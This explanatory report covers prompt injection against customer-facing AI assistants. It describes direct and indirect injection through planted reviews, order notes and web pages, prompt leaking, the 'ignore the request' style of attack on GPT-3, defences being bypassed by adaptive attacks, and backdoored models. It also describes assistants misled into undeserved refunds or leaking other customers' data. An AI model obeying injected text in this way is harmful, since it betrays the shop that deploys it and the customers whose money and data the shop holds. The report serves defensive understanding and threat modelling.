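# Prompt injection in customer-facing AI applications: threat models, attacker skill and control of inputs

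## How a customer-facing assistant is built and what prompt injection does to it

Companies increasingly use large language models, programs that answer by continuing the text they receive, to answer customers' questions about products, find parcels and handle complaints before a person has to. Prompt injection is text from someone without authority over such a product that makes the model depart from what the product's developer intended. The text may come from the customer, or from a stranger whose words the product picks up from a web page, a review or an email. An assistant that can only talk may say something silly, but one that can open customer records or send money can do real harm.

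Many of these products are chatbot plugins, ready-made add-ons that put a language model on a website. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, searched a public web archive for 17 such plugins and found them on 10,417 sites in the August 2024 edition and 17,474 in the April 2025 edition. Most of the sites belong to small businesses, but some belong to local governments, universities and international airports. When the researchers tried 200 of the sites by hand, 125 had a chatbot that answered. The count leaves out larger commercial services such as Zendesk and Intercom.

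### The parts of the product

An assistant usually involves two companies. The provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model and sells access to it. The developer builds the application around the model. A small shop often buys a plugin instead of writing its own software. The plugin's maker then supplies most of the code, and the shop fills in the settings.

The most important setting is the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation. In it, the developer tells the model what the assistant is for and what it should leave alone. On live websites, Kaya and colleagues found system prompts ranging from minimal guidance to instructions that developers had hardened against misuse.

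A model keeps no memory between replies, so it needs the conversation history again each time the customer writes. Some of the plugins keep the history on a server and some leave it with the model's provider. Eight of the 17 keep it in the visitor's browser, which sends all or part of it back with every new message. The visitor can rewrite whatever the browser sends, including this history.

The model also has no information about this week's stock or prices. Developers supply it through retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents for passages that match the customer's question and adds them to the model's input. Some plugins skip the search and add the whole page that the visitor is viewing. To fill the document store, most plugins offer a scraper, a program that collects the text of the shop's website. The scrapers that Kaya and colleagues tested mostly removed the formatting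 and kept all the visible text, so they collected customers' comments along with product descriptions.

The last component is a set of tools. A model only produces text, so it cannot track a parcel by itself. The developer gives it a list of tools with a description of each. To use one, the model outputs a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format that names the tool and the values to use. Ordinary software runs the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Plugins already offer tools for tracking shipments, booking appointments and searching the web, and a few let the chatbot run the developer's own code on the server.

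All of these pieces end up in the context, which is the text the model reads before it produces its next output. Each message in the context has a role, a label for where the message is supposed to come from: system for the developer's instructions, user for the customer, assistant for the model's own earlier output, and tool for whatever the tools returned. Providers train their models to give system messages the most weight and tool results the least, which is known as the instruction hierarchy. But the labels are only more text for the model to read, and they don't guarantee that it will follow the hierarchy. The hierarchy also depends on developers applying the labels properly. Of the 15 plugins that scraped a website's content and placed it in the context, seven labelled that content as system messages, and only one used the tool role.

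### A shop's assistant, with its context written out

Suppose an online kitchenware shop has an assistant that answers from the shop's product pages, including customer reviews. The assistant has two tools, one that looks up an order and one that issues a refund. A customer writes in about a kettle that arrived damaged. By the time the model is ready to handle the refund, its context might hold the following.

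| Part of the context | Wording | Role | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "You are the assistant of a kitchenware shop. Discuss only our products and orders. You may refund damaged goods within 30 days of delivery." | system | The developer |
| List of tools | "Look up an order. Issue a refund." | system | The developer |
| Product page | "Steel kettle, 1.7 litres, two-year guarantee." | tool | The shop's staff |
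| Review on the same page | "Boils fast. The lid on mine was loose." | tool | An earlier customer |
| Customer's message | "Order 4471 came with a cracked lid. Is that common, and can I have my money back?" | user | The current customer |
| Tool call | Look up order 4471 | assistant | The model |
| Tool result | "Steel kettle, £38, delivered six days ago. Note to driver: leave it with the neighbour." | tool | The shop's order system, except for the note, which the customer typed at the checkout |

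The last two columns do not match. The tool label covers text from the shop's staff, an earlier customer, a database and the person now asking for money. A role records the channel a message arrived through, which is a poor guide to who wrote it.

The model receives all of this as one long sequence and continues it, in this case probably with an apology and a request to refund £38. The refund software receives an order number and an amount but not the conversation, so it issues the refund unless the developer has built in a separate check.

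### Direct and indirect injection

Direct prompt injection comes from the person who is using the application. Suppose the customer, having received the refund, asks the assistant to give its next answer in the voice of a pirate and add a poem about the sea, and it does. The system prompt limited the assistant to products and orders, and an outsider's text overrode that limit, though the only harm is slight embarrassment for the shop. The request isn't technical. Simon Willison, an independent developer who has written about the subject since 2022, relayed a similar real case from September 2022. Google was demonstrating a chatbot that was supposed to talk only about dogs. A user found that it would change the subject if asked to, as long as the request also told it to say something about dogs at the end.

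In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instructions are in content that the application reads. Suppose the earlier customer adds a sentence to the kettle's review asking any AI system that reads the page to mention a cat called Biscuit. The scraper collects the review with everything else. A week later, another shopper asks whether the kettle is noisy, and the answer ends by mentioning Biscuit. The shopper cannot see where the cat came from. The shop may not be able to either, since Kaya and colleagues found that most of the plugins that scrape this kind of content show the site's owner the question and the answer but not the retrieved text. The pirate's voice ends with one conversation, but the line about the cat can appear for every shopper whose question brings up that review, until somebody deletes it.

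The example is realistic. Kaya and colleagues randomly picked 100 online shops that had a working chatbot from the most popular plugin. Where a shop displayed reviews, they asked its chatbot about particular complaints, without planting anything on the site. Thirteen chatbots answered with details from the reviews. That is probably an undercount, because the researchers stopped after five questions per chatbot and several chatbots declined to discuss individual customers.

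*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) lists other ways besides reviews to deliver an injection: web pages that a search is likely to turn up, emails to someone whose assistant reads the inbox, and instructions hidden in images. It also describes attackers who trick a user into copying a passage from a website and pasting it into the chat. The pasted text reaches the model in the user role, but the user is the victim. The paper treats this as a form of indirect injection, which seems right because the user only passed the text along and had no wish to mislead the model.

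### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

A jailbreak gets a model to break its provider's safety rules, whatever application the model runs in. Kaya and colleagues distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection by the number of parties involved. Prompt injection involves three: the provider, the developer, and an outsider whom neither has reason to trust. The outsider is the user in direct injection and the source of the external content in indirect injection. Jailbreaking involves only the provider and a user who wants to get past the provider's safeguards, regardless of what the developer wanted.

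A visitor to the kitchenware shop's site might ask the assistant to write a short Python program. Model providers don't object to such requests, so only the shop has a reason to mind, since it pays for the model's output and never meant to offer a free programming service. If the assistant complies, that is a very mild form of direct prompt injection. Kaya and colleagues used code from a customer-service chatbot as one of their measures of unintended behaviour. The case is less clear if the system prompt never told the assistant to keep to shop matters. We can then only guess what the developer intended, and one could fairly attribute the program to a gap in the instructions rather than to an attack.

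In the other, a visitor asks how to make an incendiary weapon. The shop would not want its assistant to answer, but the provider forbids the answer in every application, whatever the shop wants. A visitor who gets the answer has carried out a jailbreak through the shop's assistant.

A rough test for such cases is to imagine sending the same request to the model without a system prompt. The model would write the Python program, so that request broke only the shop's rule. It would still refuse the weapon request. Talking the assistant into refunding an undamaged kettle is clearly injection, since the refund and the rule against it both come from the shop.

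Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt that its developer wrote. A shop's assistant does this with every message, so the definition establishes that injection is possible there but not whose rule a particular request broke, which can be settled by counting the parties involved. Willison also granted that injection and jailbreaking overlap a lot. Many chat products enforce some of their safety rules through the system prompt, where injection can undo them, and some jailbreaking techniques also work against defences built to stop injection.

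His practical worry was that people would buy the wrong protection. A filter trained on known jailbreaks may well stop a request for napalm disguised as a bedtime story, but it may also let through an email that asks a personal assistant to forward the latest sales figures to a stranger. The wording of that email would be harmless almost anywhere else and is dangerous here only because the assistant can forward the figures.

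The field still uses "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" loosely. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, distinguishes them by what the attacker disguises. A jailbreak disguises a malicious request as a benign one, and an injection disguises a user's input as an instruction from the system. By this definition the pirate and the Python program are neither, because the visitor disguised nothing. This is a serious gap for public-facing products, since plain requests are the first thing the public will try. Pillar Security, a security vendor, points out in *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* that two widely used references instead class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection: the list of language-model risks from OWASP, a software-security foundation, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Anyone who reads a success rate for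 "prompt injection" therefore has to check which kind of attack the researchers ran.

The term also doesn't clearly cover every attack on an AI assistant. In August 2026 Willison described an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in which the assistant unpacked a downloaded archive and then ran code that loaded a malicious file from the archive. A reader objected that the model had never followed an instruction planted by the attacker, and Willison agreed that this was not a classic prompt injection.

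### Where the term came from

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, abandoning its assigned task. In one, he asked it to translate an English sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore that request and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks.

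*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named the problem on 12 September 2022 after SQL injection, an old weakness in websites. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. If a careless program inserts whatever a visitor types as a user name directly into a query, a visitor can type SQL instead and make the database delete a table. Developers were building on GPT-3 in the same way, by adding a customer's text to a fixed instruction. Within days, users were attacking a recruitment startup's Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and they got it to recite its instructions and threaten the president.

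Willison has since said that he named the problem but did not invent it. The company Preamble claims in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) that it disclosed the flaw privately on 3 May 2022, four months before the flaw had a name. It published this account on 22 September, after the term had spread.

Research followed in November with *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), which was written with customer-facing applications in mind. They took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of examples, treated each as a small application, and put short handwritten attacks where a user's text would go. Some attacks attempted goal hijacking, which makes the model print a phrase of the attacker's choosing, and others attempted prompt leaking, which makes it print the developer's instructions. With the most effective settings for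 each, the attacks got the model to print a hateful phrase in 58.6% of attempts and to leak its prompt in 23.6%. The most capable of the five models compared was also the easiest to hijack, while the smallest was hijacked in only 13.8% of attempts. These figures are for models from 2022 and are a poor guide to current ones.

In all of this work the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues dropped that assumption in February 2023 and introduced the term indirect prompt injection. Bing Chat, in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, could read the page the user had open, and the researchers found that instructions on the page affected the chatbot's behaviour even when the text was invisible to the user. An attacker could therefore reach other people's assistants by publishing a web page, without access to anyone's chat.

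Database programmers reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. In his first post, Willison hoped for something similar for language models. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he wrote that he had no idea how to solve the problem reliably. In April 2023 he added a note to the first post saying that such a separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models were then built.

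## Why a language model does not reliably separate instructions from data

Databases have a complete fix for SQL injection, and the way it works shows what a language model lacks.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Suppose the kitchenware shop's website lets customers find an order by surname, and the program behind the search is open to SQL injection:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = '[typed text]'
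```

This works for a customer called Smith, but a customer called O'Brien gets an error because the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark. It reads "O" as the whole surname and then cannot parse "Brien" as the next part of the command. A visitor who knows SQL can exploit this by putting a working command after the apostrophe, which the database may run.

The fix is a parameterised query, which has a gap where the typed text would go:

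```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?
value: O'Brien
```

The database parses the command while the gap is still empty, and only then compares the typed text with the surnames on file. No typed text can alter a command that the database has already parsed, so the programmer doesn't have to guess what attackers might type.

A prompt has no equivalent of that question mark. The model receives the system prompt, the customer's message and their role labels as one sequence, and computes its output from all of it. The labels look a bit like a way to separate command from value, but the model does not fix the meaning of the developer's instructions before the customer's words can affect them.

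Customers' messages are also harder to handle than surnames because they are supposed to direct the assistant. An assistant that treated "Answer in Spanish, please" as inert text would be useless. But the shop wants the model to follow only some of the customer's instructions, so the model has to judge what they mean, which a database never has to do with a parameter.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that comparing the two is dangerous. He had noticed that colleagues with experience in web security assumed the problems were alike, which could lead them to expect an equally complete fix. He thinks there may never be one, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Developers can train a model to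 favour instructions over data, or mark the data for it, but the underlying technology does not make that distinction. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites and few sites had protected themselves. He warned that prompt injection could follow the same pattern, because companies are now adding language models to their products in much the same way.

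### The confused deputy

David C proposes instead regarding the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts an idea from computer security that Norm Hardy described in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. Customers of a company that rented out computer time could run its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing file. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one customer gave the name of the billing file, the compiler wrote its output there and destroyed the billing records.

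The customer had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. The compiler was a deputy acting for both the company and the customer, and it used the company's authority to carry out the customer's request. Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. Customers can then pass on only the access they already have.

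The kitchenware shop's assistant is in the same position as Hardy's compiler because it can issue refunds and customers cannot. If a customer persuades it to refund an undamaged kettle, the refund software may check that the request came from the assistant, and the request will pass. Hardy's compiler could be fixed because its programmers could specify exactly whose permission applied to which file. A model's interpretation of language determines on whose behalf it acts, and David C argues that no fix will make that interpretation fully reliable. He therefore recommends making attacks less likely and less harmful, mainly through limits outside the model, and not using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

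This description best fits an assistant with tools, because one that can only reply with text has less authority to misuse, though it still speaks for the shop.

### Whether training could remove the problem

The argument that developers cannot fully remove prompt injection inside the model has four premises:

1. All text reaches the model as one sequence of tokens.
2. The model learns which parts of the sequence take priority, and nothing enforces what it has learned.
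3. Learned behaviour fails on some inputs.
4. An attacker can search for those inputs.

If all four premises hold, anyone who can add text to the context can, with enough effort, get the model to depart from the developer's intentions. The argument doesn't establish how much effort that takes or how often it succeeds. OpenAI seems to accept the conclusion, or something close to it. It conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Every premise is open to reasonable objections, however, and most research on defences amounts to an attempt to make one of the premises false.

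### One sequence of tokens

After software cuts a text into tokens, the model replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. In an ordinary model, the word "refund" has the same embedding in the system prompt as in a stranger's review. The model then passes information between tokens through a mechanism called attention, so a sentence in the review can affect what the model writes next.

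*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in such models. One part of the proof is that when all sources share one set of embeddings, the model cannot reliably recover where a piece of text came from. Another is that attention brings untrusted text into the same computation that determines what the model does.

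Engineers could build the model differently. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the embeddings of data. If the embedding of "refund" in an instruction is the vector *e*, its embedding in data is *Re*, where *R* is a fixed rotation. The rotation changes the vector's direction but not its length, so each token is marked as instruction or data from the start, and the model needs no extra parameters. Several models with this change were then trained in the usual way to follow instructions. They separated instructions from data much better than without the rotation, performed as well on ordinary tasks, and resisted injection better on standard tests, even without any training against attacks.

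ASIDE's rotation addresses the point about origin, but probably not the point about attention, because the rotated tokens still pass through the same layers as everything else and the model still has to learn what the rotation implies. The reported gain in robustness is well short of a guarantee. ASIDE also has only two categories, instructions and data, and a customer's message is partly both. Finally, someone has to tell the software which text is data. Kaya and colleagues found that many chatbot plugins already get this wrong with ordinary role labels, and rotating the wrong text would be no better.

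### Priority that the model learns

Providers have mainly tried to establish which instructions take priority through the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI developed in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They also started from the comparison with SQL injection but were more hopeful. They reasoned that because programmers had stopped such attacks by no longer treating users' input as privileged commands, a model might learn to rank messages by their source.

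The researchers wanted the model to follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fitted the instructions above it. They called such instructions aligned and the rest misaligned. For a car dealer's assistant, a request to speak Spanish is aligned, and a request to sell a car for a dollar is misaligned. For aligned instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. They then trained the model to respond as though the whole request had come from the top. For misaligned instructions, they mostly trained it to respond as though it had never seen them. In one training example, the system message is an instruction to list the main verbs in a text, and the text is an announcement that the model is now a greeting bot. The correct response is a list of the verbs in that announcement.

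Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this material. Its defence against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%. Its robustness improved by up to 34% against kinds of attack they had left out of the training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. Simply explaining the hierarchy in the system prompt worked far less well. However, the trained model refused more often on two sets of harmless requests that resembled attacks or asked about its instructions. The researchers wrote that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

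Later versions of the instruction hierarchy have more ranks. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a training set, ranks system messages first, followed by developer, user and tool messages, so a provider's rules can rank above a shop's. Its tasks include keeping a PIN secret and not mentioning competitors, and a program can check whether the model obeyed. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the scheme to five levels and aims to penalise serious violations more heavily than minor ones.

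Another line of work trains the model to treat data purely as data. StruQ and Meta SecAlign, for example, fine-tune a model to ignore any instruction in the part of the prompt reserved for data. The training examples pair both clean and contaminated inputs with the response the developer wanted (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *SecInfer*). This rule is stricter than the hierarchy. It suits product pages and reviews, which the assistant needs only for facts, but it doesn't suit the customer's own messages.

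One could object that the difference between learning and enforcement stops mattering once the learning is good enough. If a model prioritizes the system prompt in almost every case, a shop may not care that nothing forces the model to do so.

But the label alone does not determine which role a model attributes to a text. *Position, Role or Label* (2026) trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal state, to detect that role. When injected text sounded like a particular role, the probes showed that the model attributed it to that role. Attacks that exploited this confusion succeeded 60% of the time against leading models. A parameterised query cannot fail in this way, because the database treats the value as data however it is worded.

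Stronger training on the hierarchy also makes correct labels more important. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained this way gives more influence to any text under a privileged label, even if the label is wrong. If a plugin labels scraped content as a system message, a stranger's review can have the same authority as the shop's own instructions, and a model that has learned the hierarchy well may be more likely to follow instructions in that review.

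### Gaps in what the model has learned

Training can cover only a finite number of examples, but people can phrase an instruction in endless ways, so training leaves gaps. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) found that existing training sets left out conflicts between two goals, as opposed to conflicts that involve a constraint on how to carry out a task. Current models handled conflicts between goals poorly, and the researchers generated 9,544 training examples to fill the gap.

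A model that follows the instruction hierarchy at one level may not follow it at another. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats prompt injection as a failure of this hierarchy and measures which instruction wins when sources conflict, across 37 model variants and 2,336 scenarios. According to *Position, Role or Label*, the results showed that a model's success at ranking the system prompt above the user did not predict how well it resisted conflicting instructions in tool outputs. A shop that tests its assistant only by chatting with it could therefore learn little about how the assistant would respond to instructions planted in a review.

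*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* argues in the third part of its proof that finite training cannot certify correct behaviour across infinitely many ways of saying the same thing. This doesn't prove that every model must fail on some input, since a model could in principle behave correctly on every input anyone will ever send without anyone being able to prove it. The case that every model fails on some input is therefore mostly empirical. Researchers who have looked hard for failures have usually found them.

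A low failure rate offers less reassurance about attacks than about accidents, because attackers choose their inputs and can concentrate on the ones that make the model fail. A shop can reasonably tolerate rare accidents, since it already employs people, who also misunderstand instructions and sometimes believe false stories.

### Searching for the gaps

The main evidence on such attackers comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), which tested 12 published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They complained that most defences had been tested only against a fixed list of known attacks, or against automated attacks designed without the defence in mind, so they used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or adjusts for the particular defence.

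The researchers used four kinds of attack. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text. In reinforcement learning, one language model proposes attacks and learns from their scores. Search-based attacks keep the most promising candidates and vary them over many rounds. Human attacks came from more than 500 participants in an online contest. The researchers also considered different levels of access, from full knowledge of the model's internals to seeing only its replies.

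| Defence | What it does | Automated attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to set trusted text apart from untrusted text | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds protective wording to the prompt, against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks, against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
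| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate classifier to flag suspicious text | Search | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate classifier to flag suspicious text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a test model from a secret task | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
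| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | Search | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. Meta SecAlign, for instance, had let through 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a test in which an assistant with tools reads content containing planted instructions. The human contestants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants as a group succeeded in every scenario.

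The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence the way its inventors had. They define prompt injection as an attempt to turn a system against its user's intentions, and a jailbreak as a user's attempt to defeat the model's designer. A customer who argues with a shop's assistant for an undeserved refund fits neither definition, because that customer is a user working against the application's developer. The study therefore doesn't quite cover this case, and its results apply more directly to planted reviews and emails.

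One objection to the search premise is that real attackers lack a laboratory's budget. The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power and said they were not measuring how hard each defence was to break. Renting a cluster of processors for a day would hardly be worth it to obtain £38 for a kettle. But the contestants succeeded with only limited information about the systems they attacked, so cost is not much of a barrier in general. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in detectors, which are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. A detector may be very useful to a small shop, as long as the owner doesn't take it for a complete fix.

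Some defences have done better against adaptive attacks, at least in their inventors' own tests. Liu and colleagues have the model answer the same request several times under different system prompts and then select the answer that best fits the original task. For open-ended tasks, another language model judges which answer fits best. They designed six attacks against this method, including some meant to mislead the judging model as well. They report that the method remained highly effective, taking about 0.6 seconds per request. This is better evidence than a score on a fixed list of attacks, but inventors rarely try as hard to break their own defence as an outsider would. The judge is also a language model, and it reads text that an attacker may have influenced.

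### Attack rates in developers' system cards

Developers now publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the reports on safety testing that accompany new models. The 2026 figures are much lower than those in the table above. Most concern indirect injection, and several come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and collects successful attacks through public contests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports results from tests by OpenAI and Gray Swan. The figures for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, come from its system card, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's own results for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and VentureBeat reports Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.8.

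| Model | Setting | Who measured | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Direct injection by a user | OpenAI | 1 | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injection | OpenAI | 1 | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect; coding, computer use and tool use | Gray Swan, with OpenAI | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injection by a user | OpenAI | 1 | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection | OpenAI | 1 | 3.77% |
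| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect; coding, computer use and tool use | Gray Swan, with OpenAI | 15 | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect; Gray Swan's benchmark | Published by Anthropic | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect; Gray Swan's benchmark | Published by Anthropic | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, against an adaptive attacker | Anthropic, with a Gray Swan tool | 1 | 7.03%, or 2.09% with extra safeguards |

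The Decoder reports that Anthropic tested Opus 5 against attacks on browser agents in 129 scenarios, and none succeeded. Less than a year earlier, 4.7% of single strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in a Gray Swan test, and 33.6% succeeded within ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Models have clearly improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the tests have changed in the meantime.

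OpenAI's own figures for Astra need some care because the attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also used to train Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company built it to find weaknesses in its models. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded more often than extra attempts alone would explain. Fifteen independent tries at 0.21% each would succeed at least once about 3% of the time, but Gray Swan's estimate was 8.5%.

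Comparisons between developers are also risky. Anthropic's card gives GPT-5.6 Sol a rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, and OpenAI's card gives the same model 27.0%. The two companies evidently used different attacks or settings, so Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable. Even the order of models can change, as the less capable GPT-5.6 variants, Terra and Luna, resisted slightly better than Sol in OpenAI's own indirect tests but worse in the results Anthropic published.

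The low rates don't refute the argument about training. The 1,810 attacks in Gray Swan's test of Astra came from contests held earlier in the year, so nobody had designed them for Astra. They are much harder than the lists that Nasr and colleagues criticised, but still a fixed list. The rates are also averages over test scenarios, none of which was a shop's support chat. As TechRepublic notes, the rates are not the probability of a breach in a real product. OpenAI's direct tests come closest to a customer who argues with an assistant, and in those tests Astra resisted almost every attempt.

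A shop's assistant may not run on any of these models. Gray Swan later launched a public tracker, which it says it funds and controls itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of successful prompt injection, 2.3% within 15 attacks. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model that any company can host itself, had the highest, at 94.3%.

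## Threat models for a deployed assistant: who attacks, what they want and who is harmed

The owner of the kitchenware shop can't learn from published attack rates whether anyone would attack the shop the way the researchers did, or what the shop would lose if the attack succeeded. Security engineers work this out by writing a threat model, which states what they want to protect, from whom, and what the attacker wants, knows and can reach.

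### The elements of a threat model

A threat model has six elements: asset, attacker, goal, access, knowledge and resources.

Assets are whatever is worth protecting. The shop's assets include the money its refund tool can pay out, the fees it pays for the model, and the names, addresses and delivery notes in its order records. Its credibility is also an asset, because customers will assume that the assistant speaks for the shop.

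The attacker is anyone who might want to take or damage an asset, and the goal is the result they want. It helps to write the goal down precisely, because "make the assistant misbehave" covers both getting it to talk like a pirate and stealing someone's address, and the shop would spend very different amounts to prevent each.

Access means where the attacker can enter text and where they can see its effects. At the shop, anyone can type into the chat window, past customers can write reviews, and anyone who places an order can leave a note for the driver.

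Like any visitor, an attacker can read the shop's returns policy and ask the assistant a few questions to learn how it answers and what it refuses. A determined attacker could learn more, because the shop's chatbot may well run on a publicly available plugin. They could install the same plugin on their own site and practise there without the shop noticing.

An attacker's resources are time, money, skill and number of attempts, and they differ a lot between goals. A visitor who only wants a silly answer can start a new conversation after every failure. Refund fraud requires a real order, with a payment and usually a name and address, so someone who keeps trying leaves a traceable record.

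### Who might attack a shop's assistant

Someone who gets the assistant to talk like a pirate usually wants a screenshot to post. This takes only ordinary chat access and harms only the shop. The harm is embarrassment, which could be considerable if the person gets the assistant to say something hateful under the shop's name.

Other visitors, such as the person who asks for a Python program, want to use the model at the shop's expense. One program costs the shop very little, but the bill grows if someone writes software that sends the chat thousands of such requests. If the shop's budget runs out and the assistant stops answering, other customers lose service too. OWASP moved uncontrolled consumption of this kind from tenth place to sixth in its 2026 list of risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Respan (2026),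 a company that sells testing tools, notes in its guide to the list that limiting the number of requests doesn't help if each permitted request is expensive.

A fraudster might want a refund for an undamaged kettle. Lying about a cracked lid is ordinary fraud, because the assistant applies the shop's rule correctly to a false claim, as a human agent might. It becomes prompt injection if the fraudster admits that the kettle is fine and talks the assistant into paying anyway, or convinces it that the 30-day refund limit no longer applies. The shop loses £38 either way, so its threat model should cover both the lie and the injection, but a model that follows its instructions more faithfully will help only against the injection.

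The same fraudster might want another person's account. If the order tool accepts any order number, the fraudster, whose own order is 4471, can ask about order 4472, perhaps claiming to be the buyer's husband. The victim is another customer, who took no part in the conversation and may never learn that the shop gave away their address.

An outsider can attack without using the chat by planting text in a product review. The victims are the shoppers who later ask the assistant about that product. Liu and colleagues describe planted text that makes an AI summary of web pages direct people to a malicious site. At a shop, the equivalent might be a link to a fake payment page, which shoppers would be inclined to trust because it came from the shop's assistant.

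Indirect prompt injection is easier to test on a public assistant than on a private one. An attacker who emails a malicious instruction to a stranger's private assistant may never see what it did. If the instruction is in a product review on a shop's website, the attacker can open the shop's chat, ask about the product and keep editing the review until the assistant's reply includes the attacker's link.

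A competitor could plant text too. Liu and colleagues also describe an attacker who gets a summary of reviews to call a product useless. A rival can already post a false review without injection, but injection gives the claim more weight because it then appears to come from the shop, without the favourable reviews that surround it on the page. A rival may also want information, such as supplier prices in the assistant's document store. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man warns organisations with customer-facing chatbots about leaks of operational details like these.

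The last group of attackers works for the shop or supplies it. An employee who edits product pages but has no authority to change the refund policy might hide an instruction about refunds in a page, which is indirect injection. A developer who rewrites the system prompt for a dishonest purpose has authority over the prompt, so this isn't injection, but the shop can lose just as much.

Suppliers, such as the plugin's maker or the model's provider, can tamper with the plugin or model itself. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that a third-party model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase can trigger. Researchers have found that such backdoors can survive further training by the company that adopts the model.

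| Attacker | Goal | Access needed | Main victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joker | A funny or shocking reply | The chat | The shop |
| User after free model use | Output that the shop pays for | The chat | The shop, and other customers if the budget runs out |
| Fraudster | An undeserved refund | The chat and a real order | The shop |
| Fraudster | Another person's order or address | The chat, and a tool that can reach other people's orders | Another customer |
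| Outsider | Shoppers sent to a fake site | A review or other text that the assistant reads | Later shoppers |
| Competitor | Lost sales for the shop, or internal information | A review or the chat | The shop |
| Insider or supplier | Money, data or sabotage | Product pages, settings, plugin code or the model | The shop and its customers |

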